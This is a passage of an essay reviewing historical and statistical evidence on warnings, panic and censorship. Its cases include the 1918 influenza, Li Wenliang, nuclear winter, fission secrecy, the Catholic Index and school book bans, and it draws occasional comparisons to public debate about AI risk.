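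In Philadelphia, doctors urged the city's health director to cancel a parade to sell war bonds, but newspaper editors declined to print their warnings. More than 200,000 people gathered for the parade on 28 September. Within days over 1,000 people were dead, the city's 31 hospitals had no free beds, and officials had to close schools, churches and theatres. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* thought even the closures too alarming and told readers to talk about cheerful things instead of disease. The parade can't have caused all the deaths, since the virus had reached the city's naval yard weeks earlier, but people who knew the virus was in the city could have stayed at home.

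Besides the fear of panic, wartime editors had to consider the Sedition Act before printing gloomy news. *How to Best Protect People With Diabetes From the Impact of SARS-CoV-2* describes how governments around the world obscured the numbers of cases and deaths, and how the press and President Wilson's propaganda committee helped do so in the United States.

The suppressed warnings were true, and people seem to have coped with similar warnings where officials issued them. New York's state health commissioner, Hermann Biggs, distributed posters about a "serious epidemic" and advised people to avoid crowds, as *New York State Emergency Preparedness and Response to Influenza Pandemics 1918–2018* describes. There is no sign that this caused disorder. But New York City had a lower death rate than Philadelphia, even though Copeland reassured the public. He also required doctors to report cases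 and staggered working hours to reduce crowding on trains. *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* doubts that he ever imposed the quarantine he described to the *New York Times*. Researchers therefore can't rely on his public statements to learn what he did or which measures saved lives.

Officials could not hide the epidemic for long, because people saw their neighbours dying. But concealing an infectious disease for even a week or two can do great damage.

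### Li Wenliang

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told an online group of medical classmates that seven people connected with a seafood market had SARS, a dangerous disease that had spread from China in 2002 and 2003. An hour later he added that tests had confirmed a coronavirus but had not yet identified its type, according to the timeline in *Social Media User Behavior and Emotions during Crisis Events*. *Truth Distancing?* recounts that on 3 January the police made him sign a document admitting that he had "seriously disrupted social order". He later caught Covid-19 and died on 7 February.

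The Wuhan police accused Li of saying something untrue and of "creating panic", according to *Interaction between official institutions and influential users of rumor control*. His first message was wrong, because the virus was not SARS. On 28 January, China's Supreme People's Court acknowledged that such a report could be called a fabrication if the law were applied mechanically, but it defended the eight people accused of spreading the rumour (quoted in *Communication Mechanisms and Implications of the COVID-19 Risk Event*). The court thought the public might have been better off believing the rumour and putting on masks.

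*Who Was the First Doctor to Report the COVID-19 Outbreak in Wuhan* (Li, Cui and Zhang, 2020) points out that another doctor, Zhang Jixian, had already noticed and reported the unusual pneumonia, whereas Li, who is often remembered as the first to report it, warned colleagues privately. The authorities therefore knew about the outbreak before they reprimanded Li, but the reprimand could still keep other doctors and the public from learning of it. Ai Fen, who worked at the same hospital, later said she regretted not having kept "screaming out at the top of my voice".

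On 20 January, seventeen days after the reprimand, a leading scientist confirmed on state television that the virus was spreading between people. In *Nature* (2020), Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had begun its control measures one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had begun them three weeks earlier. Nobody can say how much of the delay came from silencing doctors and how much from officials who knew the facts but hesitated.

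Public attention to Li surged after he died. *Tracking and Analyzing Public Emotion Evolutions During COVID-19* found that posts about him by large accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, drew an average of about 28,000 comments, compared with about 11,500 for posts about the general fight against the virus. Censors removed much of what people wrote about him, according to *What do we believe in?*. The police may have largely got what they wanted during the weeks when his warning could have done most good. Their reprimand seems to have backfired badly over the whole outbreak, but the surge in attention came when everyone already knew about the virus. In March 2020 an official inquiry found the reprimand improper, and the police withdrew it and apologised to his family.

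### Do people panic when warned?

In the 1950 film *Panic in the Streets*, officials search for the source of a disease without telling the people of New Orleans about it. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) argues that disaster films have repeated this plot ever since. Sociologists have studied real disasters for about as long and have mostly found that people do not panic.

In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) separates two meanings of "panic". One is extreme and groundless fear, and the other is flight in which people abandon even their strongest obligations, as when parents leave young children behind. He concluded that such flight is very rare. A Swedish radio station once broadcast a fictitious report of an accident at a nuclear plant, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. Researchers who surveyed the audience found that fewer than 10% had believed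 the broadcast, fewer than 1% had done anything in response, and nobody had fled.

People can also die because they are not alarmed enough. In 1977, a fire at a supper club in Kentucky killed 165 people. In *Panic*, Clarke (2002) describes customers queuing calmly at the exits until smoke and flames entered the room. Some then screamed, pushed or climbed over tables, but few attacked or shoved aside weaker people. Clarke thinks more customers would have survived if they had felt the urgency sooner.

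Clarke argues that officials nevertheless withhold bad news because they expect panic. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the company's representatives played down its seriousness even to government officials. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) propose that people in power can also cause panic or panic themselves. They draw partly on the American anthrax attacks of 2001, and call their argument "evocative, not definitive". That caution is still appropriate, because a review published in 2026, *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, found 21 relevant studies, of which 13 were theoretical. Only one directly compared the preferred responses of people who believed such myths with those of people who did not.

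The research on flight has limits. Quarantelli told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies he would struggle to cite more than "a very few marginal instances" of panic, but those studies were not a random sample of disasters, and Clarke concedes that there is no statistical evidence that panic is rare. Most of the studies also describe what people did once they were in danger. To learn whether a warning does harm, researchers would need to compare people who received it with similar people who did not.

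Quarantelli's definition also excludes a good deal, including financial panics, which he leaves to economists. Yet a truthful warning can set off a bank run, in which each depositor acts sensibly by withdrawing money before the others and together they ruin a bank that might have survived. When Covid-19 spread in China, people rushed to buy masks and disinfectant, according to *Conceptualizing COVID-19 and Public Panic with the Moderating Role of Media Use*, and some residents hurried out of Wuhan before the city closed. Hoarding can leave nurses without masks, and travellers can carry a virus, even though neither reaction is the selfish stampede shown in films. *Panic, Psycho-Behavioral Responses, and Risk Perception* used a survey measure of panic and put its prevalence in China early in the pandemic at 23%, compared with 6 to 13% in earlier studies. That result and Quarantelli's can both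 be correct, because the survey measured distress and his work concerns flight.

People who hear that AI may kill everyone, unlike people warned of a fire, may also see no way to escape. Disaster researchers have observed that people flee when they see a chance of escape, and that people trapped in a sunken submarine or a collapsed mine don't panic. If so, a warning about AI is unlikely to cause mass flight. But the research doesn't rule out despair, and evidence that most people stay calm isn't very reassuring if the danger comes from a violent few.

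### *The Population Bomb*

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist known for his work on butterflies, published *The Population Bomb* in May 1968. He wrote on the first page that the battle to feed humanity was over and that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" in the decade ahead. The book had sold more than two million copies by 1971, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* over 20 times, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*.

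The forecast failed badly. Famine killed perhaps a few million people in the 1970s, mostly in places disrupted by war or misgovernment, while the world's population kept growing. A failed forecast does not always discredit a warning, since people may have heeded it and averted the danger. Ehrlich can't claim this for India, where farmers had begun planting high-yielding wheat before his book appeared. Their wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. An online encyclopaedia's entry on *The Population Bomb* quotes Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, defending it on the different ground that their scenarios dealt with problems people ought to have been thinking about. That may justify the scenarios, but it doesn't justify the prediction on the book's first page.

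The most serious charge against the book concerns sterilisation. Indira Gandhi's government ruled India under a state of emergency from June 1975 to 1977. During that time, doctors sterilised an estimated 8 million people under conditions ranging "from financial inducement to outright coercion" (Manchester Times' *The long shadow of Paul Ehrlich's 'Population Bomb'*). Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* describes quotas for local officials, and men who lost food rations or housing permits if they refused sterilisation. Hayward's *Fatal Mis-Conception*, a review of Matthew Connelly's history of population control, says surgeons operated on 80-year-olds and on men who did not understand what was happening. In the state of Maharashtra, 16% of the men had sepsis or unhealed wounds.

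In 1967 India's health minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, proposed sterilising all Indian men with three or more children. Paul Ehrlich supported the proposal, writing that the United States should have encouraged Chandrasekhar and supplied helicopters and surgical instruments. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* traces India's sterilisation campaign of the 1970s to the chapter in which Ehrlich gave this support, but Ehrlich had taken the idea from India. India had run a national family planning programme since 1952, with money and advice from the Ford Foundation. The prime minister's son Sanjay was the driving force behind the 1970s campaign, and he believed that fewer births would relieve pressure on land, jobs and housing.

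India would therefore still have had the programme, the foreign donors, the proposal and Sanjay Gandhi without Ehrlich. Pulitzer Center's *India* (2015) describes his book as building on fears that were already spreading. It is unreasonable to attribute 8 million sterilisations to the book. Ehrlich did, however, endorse coercion in print to a very large audience, and he helped make it respectable among Americans whose government and foundations were paying for population programmes. No one has measured how much that contributed to the sterilisations.

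Nobody suppressed *The Population Bomb*, so the fourth question is how much its promotion added to a belief that was already common, which is unknown. But the sterilisation campaign shows the harm that suppressing criticism can do. Indira Gandhi's government jailed opposition leaders and censored the press, which left victims with few ways to make the abuses known. When she allowed an election in March 1977, Indians voted her out of office, and resentment of the sterilisations was one of the main reasons.

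### Nuclear winter

Ehrlich was also prominent in the next major scientific alarm, over nuclear winter. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to freeze the interiors of continents. *Science* published their paper on 23 December, but Sagan had already described the danger on 30 October in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers. His article appeared on the eve of a conference in Washington at which he and Ehrlich were the main attractions. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) reports that the organisers had hired a public relations firm in April.

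Whether this was amplification depends on more than the date. Experts had reviewed the work before *Parade* printed anything, though other scientists could not yet read the paper and check it. The greater problem was that the calculation treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, leaving out winds and the warmth of the oceans. In its main scenario, inland temperatures fell to between −15°C and −25°C. By 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, using a three-dimensional model, had found a much milder cooling, which they compared to autumn.

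Critics attacked both the model and Sagan's motives. The physicist Russell Seitz wrote in a letter to *Nature*, reprinted in his *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), that better models had "dramatically reduced the extent and severity" of the cooling. The complaint that Sagan wanted to weaken support for nuclear weapons could be true whether or not the original forecast was correct, so it is not evidence about the effects of smoke. Sagan stated his politics openly. In *Nuclear Winter* (1983), he pointed out that the world had fewer than 3,000 cities of 100,000 people or more, and concluded that the superpowers had vastly more weapons than deterrence required. That argument did not depend on the cooling. Brian Martin observed in his 1988 essay *Nuclear winter* that both camps claimed the authority of science, and that some people in each had political aims.

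Scientists still disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise. Soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years, whereas rain soon washes out soot at lower altitudes. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, modelled the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to change the climate much. Lili Xia and colleagues, in *Nature Food* (2022), assumed that more would reach the stratosphere. They estimated that famine could kill over 2 billion people after such a war and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The danger is still credible, although scientists can no longer support the figures given with such confidence in 1983.

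Hawkish critics feared that the warning would weaken public support for deterrence, but there is little evidence that it did. NATO kept its nuclear weapons, and Ronald Reagan, who was modernising the American ones, won re-election in 1984. NTI's *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation* puts the article's readership at 10 million and credits Sagan with changing the argument over whether either side could win a nuclear war. The number of warheads began to fall after 1986, but the Cold War was also ending, and we can't tell from a magazine's circulation how much the article contributed. Sagan did lose some authority because of the publicity. In 1991 he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming across much of South Asia, but the smoke stayed low, and his critics could cite the warning as a failure.

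### The secrecy over fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, realised in 1933 that a nuclear reaction started by one neutron and releasing two could set off a chain reaction that yielded enormous energy. In December 1938, scientists discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. A chain reaction in uranium was possible only if each splitting, or fission, released enough neutrons, and Szilard wanted to keep Germany from learning whether it did. Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" when Szilard raised this with him at Columbia University.

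In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart quotes Szilard's explanation of his disagreement with Fermi. Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. The same explanation could describe many arguments about AI.

Fermi agreed to delay publication if a majority wished it. By early April 1939 Szilard's circle had support from physicists in Britain, several American laboratories and, reluctantly, Niels Bohr, but they still needed Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the team to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but delay printing. The French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". A news agency had reported that Americans had already found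 neutrons from fission, but these were stray delayed neutrons that could not sustain a chain reaction.

Joliot's team also had better reasons. They believed in open science, and they needed credit for discoveries to win funding for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. On 22 April *Nature* published their estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true average is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

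The second attempt at secrecy succeeded. In early 1940 Szilard withheld his calculations for a reactor and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi then found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, which made graphite a promising material for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper at the suggestion that he keep this secret, but complied when an administrator at Columbia asked him to. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper explaining how a reactor could make what we now call plutonium. Turner didn't realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of Turner's process without seeing its significance. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal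 editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what was published on fission in the United States, although it had no legal authority.

Walther Bothe tested German graphite in January 1941 and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggested that secrecy kept them from seeing Fermi's figure for carbon, which would have exposed Bothe's mistake and might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

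The explanation has since become much less convincing. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reconstructed the measurement. Physicists on both sides observed how far neutrons diffused through a block of graphite and inferred the absorption from

absorption = 1 ÷ (3*N*²*sL*²)

where *N* is the density of atoms, *L* the diffusion length and *s* how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Both sides used a value for *s* about a fifth too low. Correcting it lowers Bothe's result from 9.2 to about 7.7 millibarns, the unit in which physicists measure absorption. That is still very close to the 7.8 that a German colleague had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. Pure carbon absorbs about 3.2, and the American graphites came out between 4.1 and 5.5. Boron, which absorbs neutrons greedily, accounted for most of the difference,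 and heating could not remove it.

Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, had found the boron by April 1941. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew the graphite was impure but thought that making it purer was practically impossible. Germany was also desperately short of coke, the raw material for graphite, because its steel industry needed it. The Americans succeeded after finding an exceptionally clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and taking over a manufacturer's production. Had Fermi published in 1940, German physicists might have looked for boron sooner, but they would still have lacked that coke.

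The physicists kept their secret, but it may not have mattered much. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Katja Grace, concludes that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that it was far behind for other reasons. The Nazis never built the bomb the physicists feared, and the secrecy may even have helped to alert the Soviet Union. According to the Linda Hall Library, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that foreign scientists must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies had already reported British work on one, so his letter was not the only warning Stalin had.

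In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, describes a longer-lasting drawback of the physicists' voluntary arrangement. It became civilian government secrecy and then, by 1943, military secrecy. Its founders expected the secrecy to be temporary, and in 1946 the army proposed releasing much of the withheld research, according to APS News (2024), but secrecy about bombs became permanent.

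### Technical secrets and public arguments

Szilard's campaign is the best precedent for people who want scientists to keep dangerous knowledge secret, but it is a poor one for silence about a public argument. He needed the cooperation of only a few laboratories. If *n* parties each independently keep a secret with probability *k*, the chance that it holds is *kⁿ*. With *k* at 0.95, five laboratories keep it 77% of the time, and a hundred people less than 1%. Joliot alone broke the pact of 1939. An argument that thousands of people already know can no longer be kept secret.

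The argument for AI risk is also easier to rediscover than the fission results were. Measuring neutrons from fission took ingenuity and a powerful radioactive source, and in early 1939 only the groups in Paris and New York were doing it properly. Working out that a machine more capable than people might be hard to control takes no equipment, so if one author were suppressed, another would soon publish the same argument.

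As in Kaufman's vaccine example, secrecy about fission did not stop experts from checking the evidence, because Breit's committee circulated withheld papers among selected physicists. The public lost very little by not knowing how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, because nobody outside a laboratory could have used the number. But a warning about influenza is useful only if the public hears it. Voters also can't decide whether to restrict AI if the people who understand the danger, or who think it imaginary, keep quiet.

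Some knowledge about AI does resemble the carbon measurement. If one company discovered a method for making systems much more capable, the method would be an information hazard, and the company might reasonably keep it secret while still warning everyone about where such methods lead. Szilard both kept secrets and gave warnings. In the summer of 1939, a few months after failing to stop Joliot's paper, he and Albert Einstein drafted a letter telling President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Wellerstein doubts that the letter had much effect, although it is often credited with starting the American bomb project and so looks like a precedent for the claim that warnings about AI attract people to build it. He traces the project to a British report of 1941, which persuaded American science administrators that a bomb would be easier to build than they had thought.

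## Statistical studies of the Catholic Index of Forbidden Books

The Index of Forbidden Books was the Catholic Church's list of authors and works that Catholics could not lawfully print, sell or read. The University of Paris issued the first formal list in 1544, and other universities, cities and inquisitions followed. Rome published its own list in 1559 and a revised version in 1564. The Church kept the Index until 1966.

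The Index named some authors and left thousands of others alone, which gives economists the comparison group that Galileo's trial lacks.

### Fewer forbidden authors in print

Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2023), in *Freedom of the Press?*, looked for 2,118 authors from the sixteenth-century lists in the Universal Short Title Catalogue, a database of known books from the first two centuries of European printing. Listed authors had written about 96,000 of its 710,000 editions. For each index, the economists took the cities within 500 kilometres of the place that issued it, and recorded which authors printers there had published in the three decades before and after. Their method is difference-in-differences, which in simplified form estimates

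*printed* = *d* × (*listed* × *after*) + author effect + city effect + decade effect

Here *printed* is 1 if a city's printers published the author in that decade and 0 if they didn't. The author effect accounts for lasting differences in popularity between writers, and the decade effect accounts for changes that affected all writers. With both included, *d* is the change for listed authors minus the change for everyone else.

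Before 1544, the average chance that a city's printers would publish an author on the Paris list in a given decade was 6.6%. After the list appeared, that chance fell by 1.5 percentage points, or 23%, relative to other authors. The number of editions fell by about 32%, though that estimate is less certain. In an earlier version of the paper, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) reported that the chance fell by about two-thirds, because they divided the same 1.5-point drop by a starting chance of 2.3%. A footnote in the 2023 version still gives the two-thirds figure, but that version's tables support only the 23% figure.

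The lists had more effect in the territory of the authorities that issued them. The next table gives the chance that a city's printers would publish a listed author in a given decade, and how many percentage points it fell. Falls marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| Index | Chance before, inside territory | Fall inside | Chance before, outside | Fall outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
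| Paris, 1544 | 6.5% | 2.1 | 6.6% | 1.3 |
| Louvain, 1546 | 3.6% | 2.5 | 6.8% | 1.0 |
| Venice, 1549 | 3.2% | 3.0 | 6.1% | 1.2 |
| Rome, 1559 | 1.0% | 0.4 | 1.6% | 0.5 (n.s.) |
| Antwerp, 1569 | 2.7% | 0.5 (n.s.) | 4.4% | 0.3 (n.s.) |
| Parma, 1580 | 0.8% | 0.7 | 2.8% | 0.5 |
| Munich, 1582 | 0.9% | 1.2 | 4.0% | 0.2 (n.s.) |

*Books, Readers, Printers*, from the Autonomous University of Barcelona, states that books on an index stopped being published within its jurisdiction unless censors had corrected them. That is nearly right for Venice, where the fall in the chance of publication was almost as large as the starting chance, but French printers went on publishing most of what they had published before. In Munich the fall exceeds the starting chance, which is possible only if printing of those authors would otherwise have increased. A percentage fall from the starting level is therefore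 only a rough guide to the prevention rate.

Becker and colleagues conclude that the indexes worked only where their issuers had legal power, but their figures also show smaller falls outside those territories. Printers abroad may have lost customers in the censored market. Louvain, which is within 500 kilometres of Paris, issued its own list two years later, so some of the effect credited to Paris may be Louvain's. Another possible explanation is that readers everywhere were tiring of the first generation of reformers. The economists tried to rule this out by adjusting for the year each author was first printed, which barely changed the results. Listed and unlisted authors had also followed similar trends before most of the indexes.

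Comparing the periods before and after an index can't detect suppression that had already succeeded, so it may make the most thorough censors look the least effective. In Spain, for example, the Inquisition had been prosecuting heresy since 1478. Spanish printers published almost none of the listed authors even before the Spanish index of 1551, so the index had little left to prevent.

Some printers may have complied out of piety rather than fear. Printing of listed authors generally fell further in cities surrounded by places named after saints, which Becker and colleagues used as a rough sign of piety. Printers also seem to have avoided authors more than particular books, since printing generally fell about as much for authors condemned for a single work as for those condemned for everything they had written.

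Firms near Paris that had printed a listed author before 1544 produced about 63% fewer editions afterwards, relative to other firms. About three-fifths of the lost editions were by writers who were not on the lists. Part of this fall may come from how the economists chose the firms. The firms that had printed a listed author were all in business before 1544, while the comparison group could include firms that opened later, and some of the older firms would have closed anyway.

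### Where notable people settled

To see whether censorship drove talented people away, Becker and colleagues used a database built from Wikipedia and Wikidata to identify 32,156 notable people who were born or died in a European town between 1450 and 1650. They treated the place of death as the last place of work and counted people as migrants if they died somewhere other than their birthplace.

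Towns that printed more forbidden books attracted more notable migrants in the following decade, after allowing for the total number of books printed there. A 1% increase in forbidden books was associated with a 0.041% increase in migrants, so doubling forbidden books would correspond to roughly 3% more migrants. The link was strongest for academics and for forbidden books in everyday languages rather than Latin. Forbidden printing in one decade did not predict how many migrants had arrived in the decade before, which counts against the idea that scholars came first and created the demand for forbidden books.

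This is weaker evidence than the comparison of authors. A prince who tolerated dissent, or a town council that turned Protestant, could have attracted both scholars and printers of forbidden books. The effect is also small, and it concerns where people worked. A scholar who left Bologna for Basel was a loss to Bologna, but could go on writing.

The claim about city growth is weaker still. In 2021 Becker and colleagues reported that cities grew faster when forbidden works made up a larger share of their printing. The 2023 version omits that analysis, although its conclusion still includes the claim that defiant cities grew faster.

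### What Italian scholars did not write

A mathematician who stays at home and takes up a safer subject is harder to trace than one who emigrates. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) tried to estimate the resulting loss of scholarship. They listed members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, counted the editions of each scholar's work in modern library catalogues, and checked which scholars had appeared on the Index. The paper's figures for Europe include Italian scholars.

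| Period | Median publications per published scholar, Italy | Same, Europe | Share of published Italian scholars censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–69 | 72 | 27 | 7% |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 53 | 11% |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 61 | 8% |
| 1610–79 | 40 | 59 | 7% |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 51 | 5% |

Early in this period, censored scholars had far more publications than their colleagues, but the gap narrowed over time. Blasutto and de la Croix suggest that the most talented scholars turned to subjects the Church approved of. They give the example of Michelangelo Ricci, a competent Roman mathematician who abandoned mathematics and became an authority on canon law.

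To estimate what would have happened without the Index, they built a structural model, a set of equations describing how people behave, and chose the numbers in it to fit the data. Each generation goes through four steps:

1. Scholars read books from the previous generation, some of which comply with Church teaching and some of which don't. The mix depends on what printers produced.
2. Each scholar keeps the best idea of each kind, tries to improve on it, and drafts one compliant book and one non-conformist book.
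3. A printer publishes one of the two drafts, depending on their quality and the price each kind of book fetches.
4. The Church makes a fraction *c* of the non-conformist books unavailable, so the next generation has fewer of them to learn from.

In the model, the printer therefore chooses between safe and risky work, although the paper describes the result as a movement of talent. In *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, Comino, Galasso and Graziano studied such printers in Venice, which had little censorship until 1547, when a shift in the European balance of power changed its relationship with the papacy. They compared printers who had specialised in transgressive books with those who hadn't. According to Blasutto and de la Croix, the study found that censorship affected how much firms published, and its evidence suggests that printers did choose between safe and risky work.

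If *m* is the non-conformist share in one generation and *m*′ the share in the next, the model's equation can take the form

*m*′ ÷ (1 − *m*′) = (1 − *c*) × [*m* ÷ (1 − *m*)]²

The square creates positive feedback. When non-conformist books are common, scholars have more of them to learn from and write better ones, so printers choose them more often. The same happens with compliant books when those are common.

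Blasutto and de la Croix estimated that the Church censored 18% of non-conformist books. By their estimates, the non-conformist share fell from 52% in 1470–1539 to about 48%, then 41%, then 29% by 1680–1749. Without censorship it would have risen to 62%, so the estimated effect of the Index is 33 percentage points, larger than the 23-point fall. Fairly light censorship had this effect because each generation inherited the losses of the one before.

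Because of the square, the result also depends heavily on the starting share of non-conformist work. Without censorship, such work eventually takes over if it starts above 50% and dies out if it starts below. Censoring 18% of it raises that threshold to about 55%. The estimated starting share for Italy falls between the two thresholds. If the share had been 49% or 56%, the Index would not have changed the eventual outcome in the model.

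The share of scholars with censored work fell from 11% to 5%, but Blasutto and de la Croix had to estimate the number of non-conformists with a model. In the main version, censors catch a constant 18% of non-conformists once censorship begins, so a fall in the share of scholars censored implies that a smaller share were writing non-conformist books. If the censors became less diligent, non-conformity may have declined much less. Blasutto and de la Croix acknowledge that Church policy may have changed, and they also tried a version in which the rate of censorship varies.

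Their main conclusion is that the average natural logarithm of publications per scholar in 1680–1749 would have been 43% higher without censorship. Averaging logarithms keeps a few scholars with thousands of editions from dominating the result. In the model, the average log is 4.2 with censorship, or about 67 publications, and 6.0 without it, or about 400. The 43% increase in the average log therefore means that the typical scholar would have had about six times as many publications.

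A percentage change in a logarithm is hard to interpret because it depends on the unit of counting. If publications had been counted in dozens, the same sixfold increase would have raised the average log by about 105%. The sixfold figure is easier to understand but harder to believe. British scholars of the same period had an average log of 4.66, or about 106 publications, so scholars in an uncensored Italy would have published nearly four times as much as they did. Blasutto and de la Croix also apply the 43% to Italy's actual average of 3.40, which is lower than the model's. That gives an average log of 4.88, which is slightly above Britain's and means a little over four times Italy's actual output. This estimate is more plausible, but it still implies a very large loss.

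Blasutto and de la Croix attribute about half the loss to printers switching to compliant books and the other half to a decline in the quality of work within each field. Taken alone, switching accounts for 83% of the loss and declining quality for 68%. The two overlap because less is lost by switching away from non-conformist work once that work has got worse, and the roughly equal split comes from dividing the overlap in proportion. Under any reasonable division, switching is a large part of the damage. A historian who counted only banned books would miss it, because the books printed instead, such as treatises on canon law in place of mathematics, were legal.

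### What else was happening in Italy

Italian income per head fell by about 20% after 1470, as trade moved towards the Atlantic ports. When Blasutto and de la Croix held income constant in the model, average log publications rose by 12%, compared with 43% when they removed censorship. Doing both raised the average by 78%, more than the sum of the two, because poverty and censorship made each other's effects worse. Plague also struck repeatedly in the seventeenth century, but shorter lives made a difference of at most 5% in that century and almost none by the eighteenth.

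These comparisons probably understate the other causes. In the model, lower income matters only because people buy fewer books. A poorer Italy could also have had fewer patrons, and ambitious scholars could have gone to London or Paris for the company of other scientists. The model leaves out such causes, so its estimate of the effect of censorship may include their effects. Blasutto and de la Croix repeated the analysis with different samples, measures of output and kinds of censorship, and got gains of 27% to 59%. That is reassuring about those choices, but the versions share most of their structure.

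The model is better tested against data it was not fitted to. When run for Great Britain with no censorship and a lower starting stock of knowledge, it roughly matched Britain's rise. But England licensed its press for most of the period, until 1695, so it was not really uncensored. Other countries give mixed support. Median publications in Spain and Portugal, where censorship was thorough, fell from 33 in 1540–1609 to 6 in 1680–1749. But they also fell in France, from 87 to 62, although France did not accept the Roman Index.

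Another weakness of the edition counts is that they include reprints issued long after an author's death, so every modern edition of Galileo raises the figure for his generation. If the ban made some authors more famous, it may have led to more reprints of their work, causing the counts to exaggerate how much better they were than their colleagues.

### How censorship could succeed and do damage

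Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2022) called censorship a mixed blessing for the Church, which reduced dissent but lost creative minds. The two results are compatible. The Church wanted fewer people to print and read heresy, and listed authors did lose printers, but it had not set out to reduce Italy's scientific output. In the earlier inequality, the prevention rate *p* was positive but often modest, while the side costs *C* may have been enormous.

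The damage also depended on the Index's success. If printers had ignored it, they would have had no reason to switch to safer books. A ban that backfires may leave scholarship largely unharmed, but when a ban works, every printer and scholar learns which subjects to avoid. The Index is therefore a poor precedent for anyone who expects censorship to fail or expects effective censorship to do little harm.

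It is less clear whether the Church prevented the harm it feared. Italy stayed Catholic, but inquisitors and Catholic princes also worked towards that, and the studies measure printing rather than belief. They also count publications regardless of whether they were true. Robin Vose, whose history of the Index was reviewed in Reading Religion, argues that the censors did some good by stopping falsehoods and badly researched books. Some of the missing publications would no doubt have been worthless, but by Blasutto and de la Croix's measure, the early censored scholars were the ones whose work later generations most wanted to read.

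## Field studies of modern bans, internet blocks and account removals

The Index worked best where the authority that issued it could punish the printers. Most people who restrict ideas today control much less. A school board can remove a book from its own libraries but not from those in the next town, and a social media company can close an account but can't stop its owner from opening one elsewhere. The effects of modern restrictions are easier to measure than those of sixteenth-century bans, because libraries, websites and app stores record what people borrow, read and download.

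### Banned library books

In the 2021–22 school year, American school districts banned books at a record rate, many of them about race, gender or sexuality. Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Book Bans in American Libraries*, obtained borrowing records for 38 states from a company that supplies libraries. They identified 468 recent books that a school or public library had banned, and concentrated on the 25 banned most often. They compared these with 349 books on other subjects that people had been borrowing about as often. In the six months after their first bans, borrowing of the 25 books rose by 12% relative to the comparison books.

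This is good evidence of backfire, but for very few books. Borrowing of the other 443 titles rose by about 1%, which could easily be chance, and the estimate rules out a change of more than about 3% in either direction.

Publicity probably explains the difference. Libraries often banned one of the 25 titles on its own, but they banned about 80% of the 468 books only in batches of eight or more. Newspapers and Twitter users also gave the 25 more attention. Even among the 25, borrowing rose by about a quarter for the titles most visible on Twitter and hardly changed for the rest. But Ananthakrishnan and colleagues counted tweets from after the bans as well as before, and people tweet about books they are already reading, so popularity may have caused some of the visibility.

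George Mason University's *Book bans are not what they seem* (2025) reports the researchers' estimate that a banned title sold an extra 90 to 360 copies a month on Amazon. The estimate is rough because they derived it from sales ranks. The borrowing figure understates demand, because a library can't lend more copies than it owns.

The borrowing records are totals for each state, so they can't show what happened in the libraries that imposed the bans. A ban could have stopped all borrowing there while increasing it everywhere else. Suppose it cuts off a share *s* of a book's readers completely and raises borrowing among the others by a fraction *g*. Total borrowing falls only if

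*s* > *g* ÷ (1 + *g*)

In states with no bans, borrowing of the 25 titles rose by about 11%. At that rate (*g* = 0.11), a ban would have to cover about a tenth of a book's readers to reduce the total number of readers. The most frequently banned title that school year was banned 41 times, in a country with roughly 13,000 school districts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues caution that their results do not apply to a national ban.

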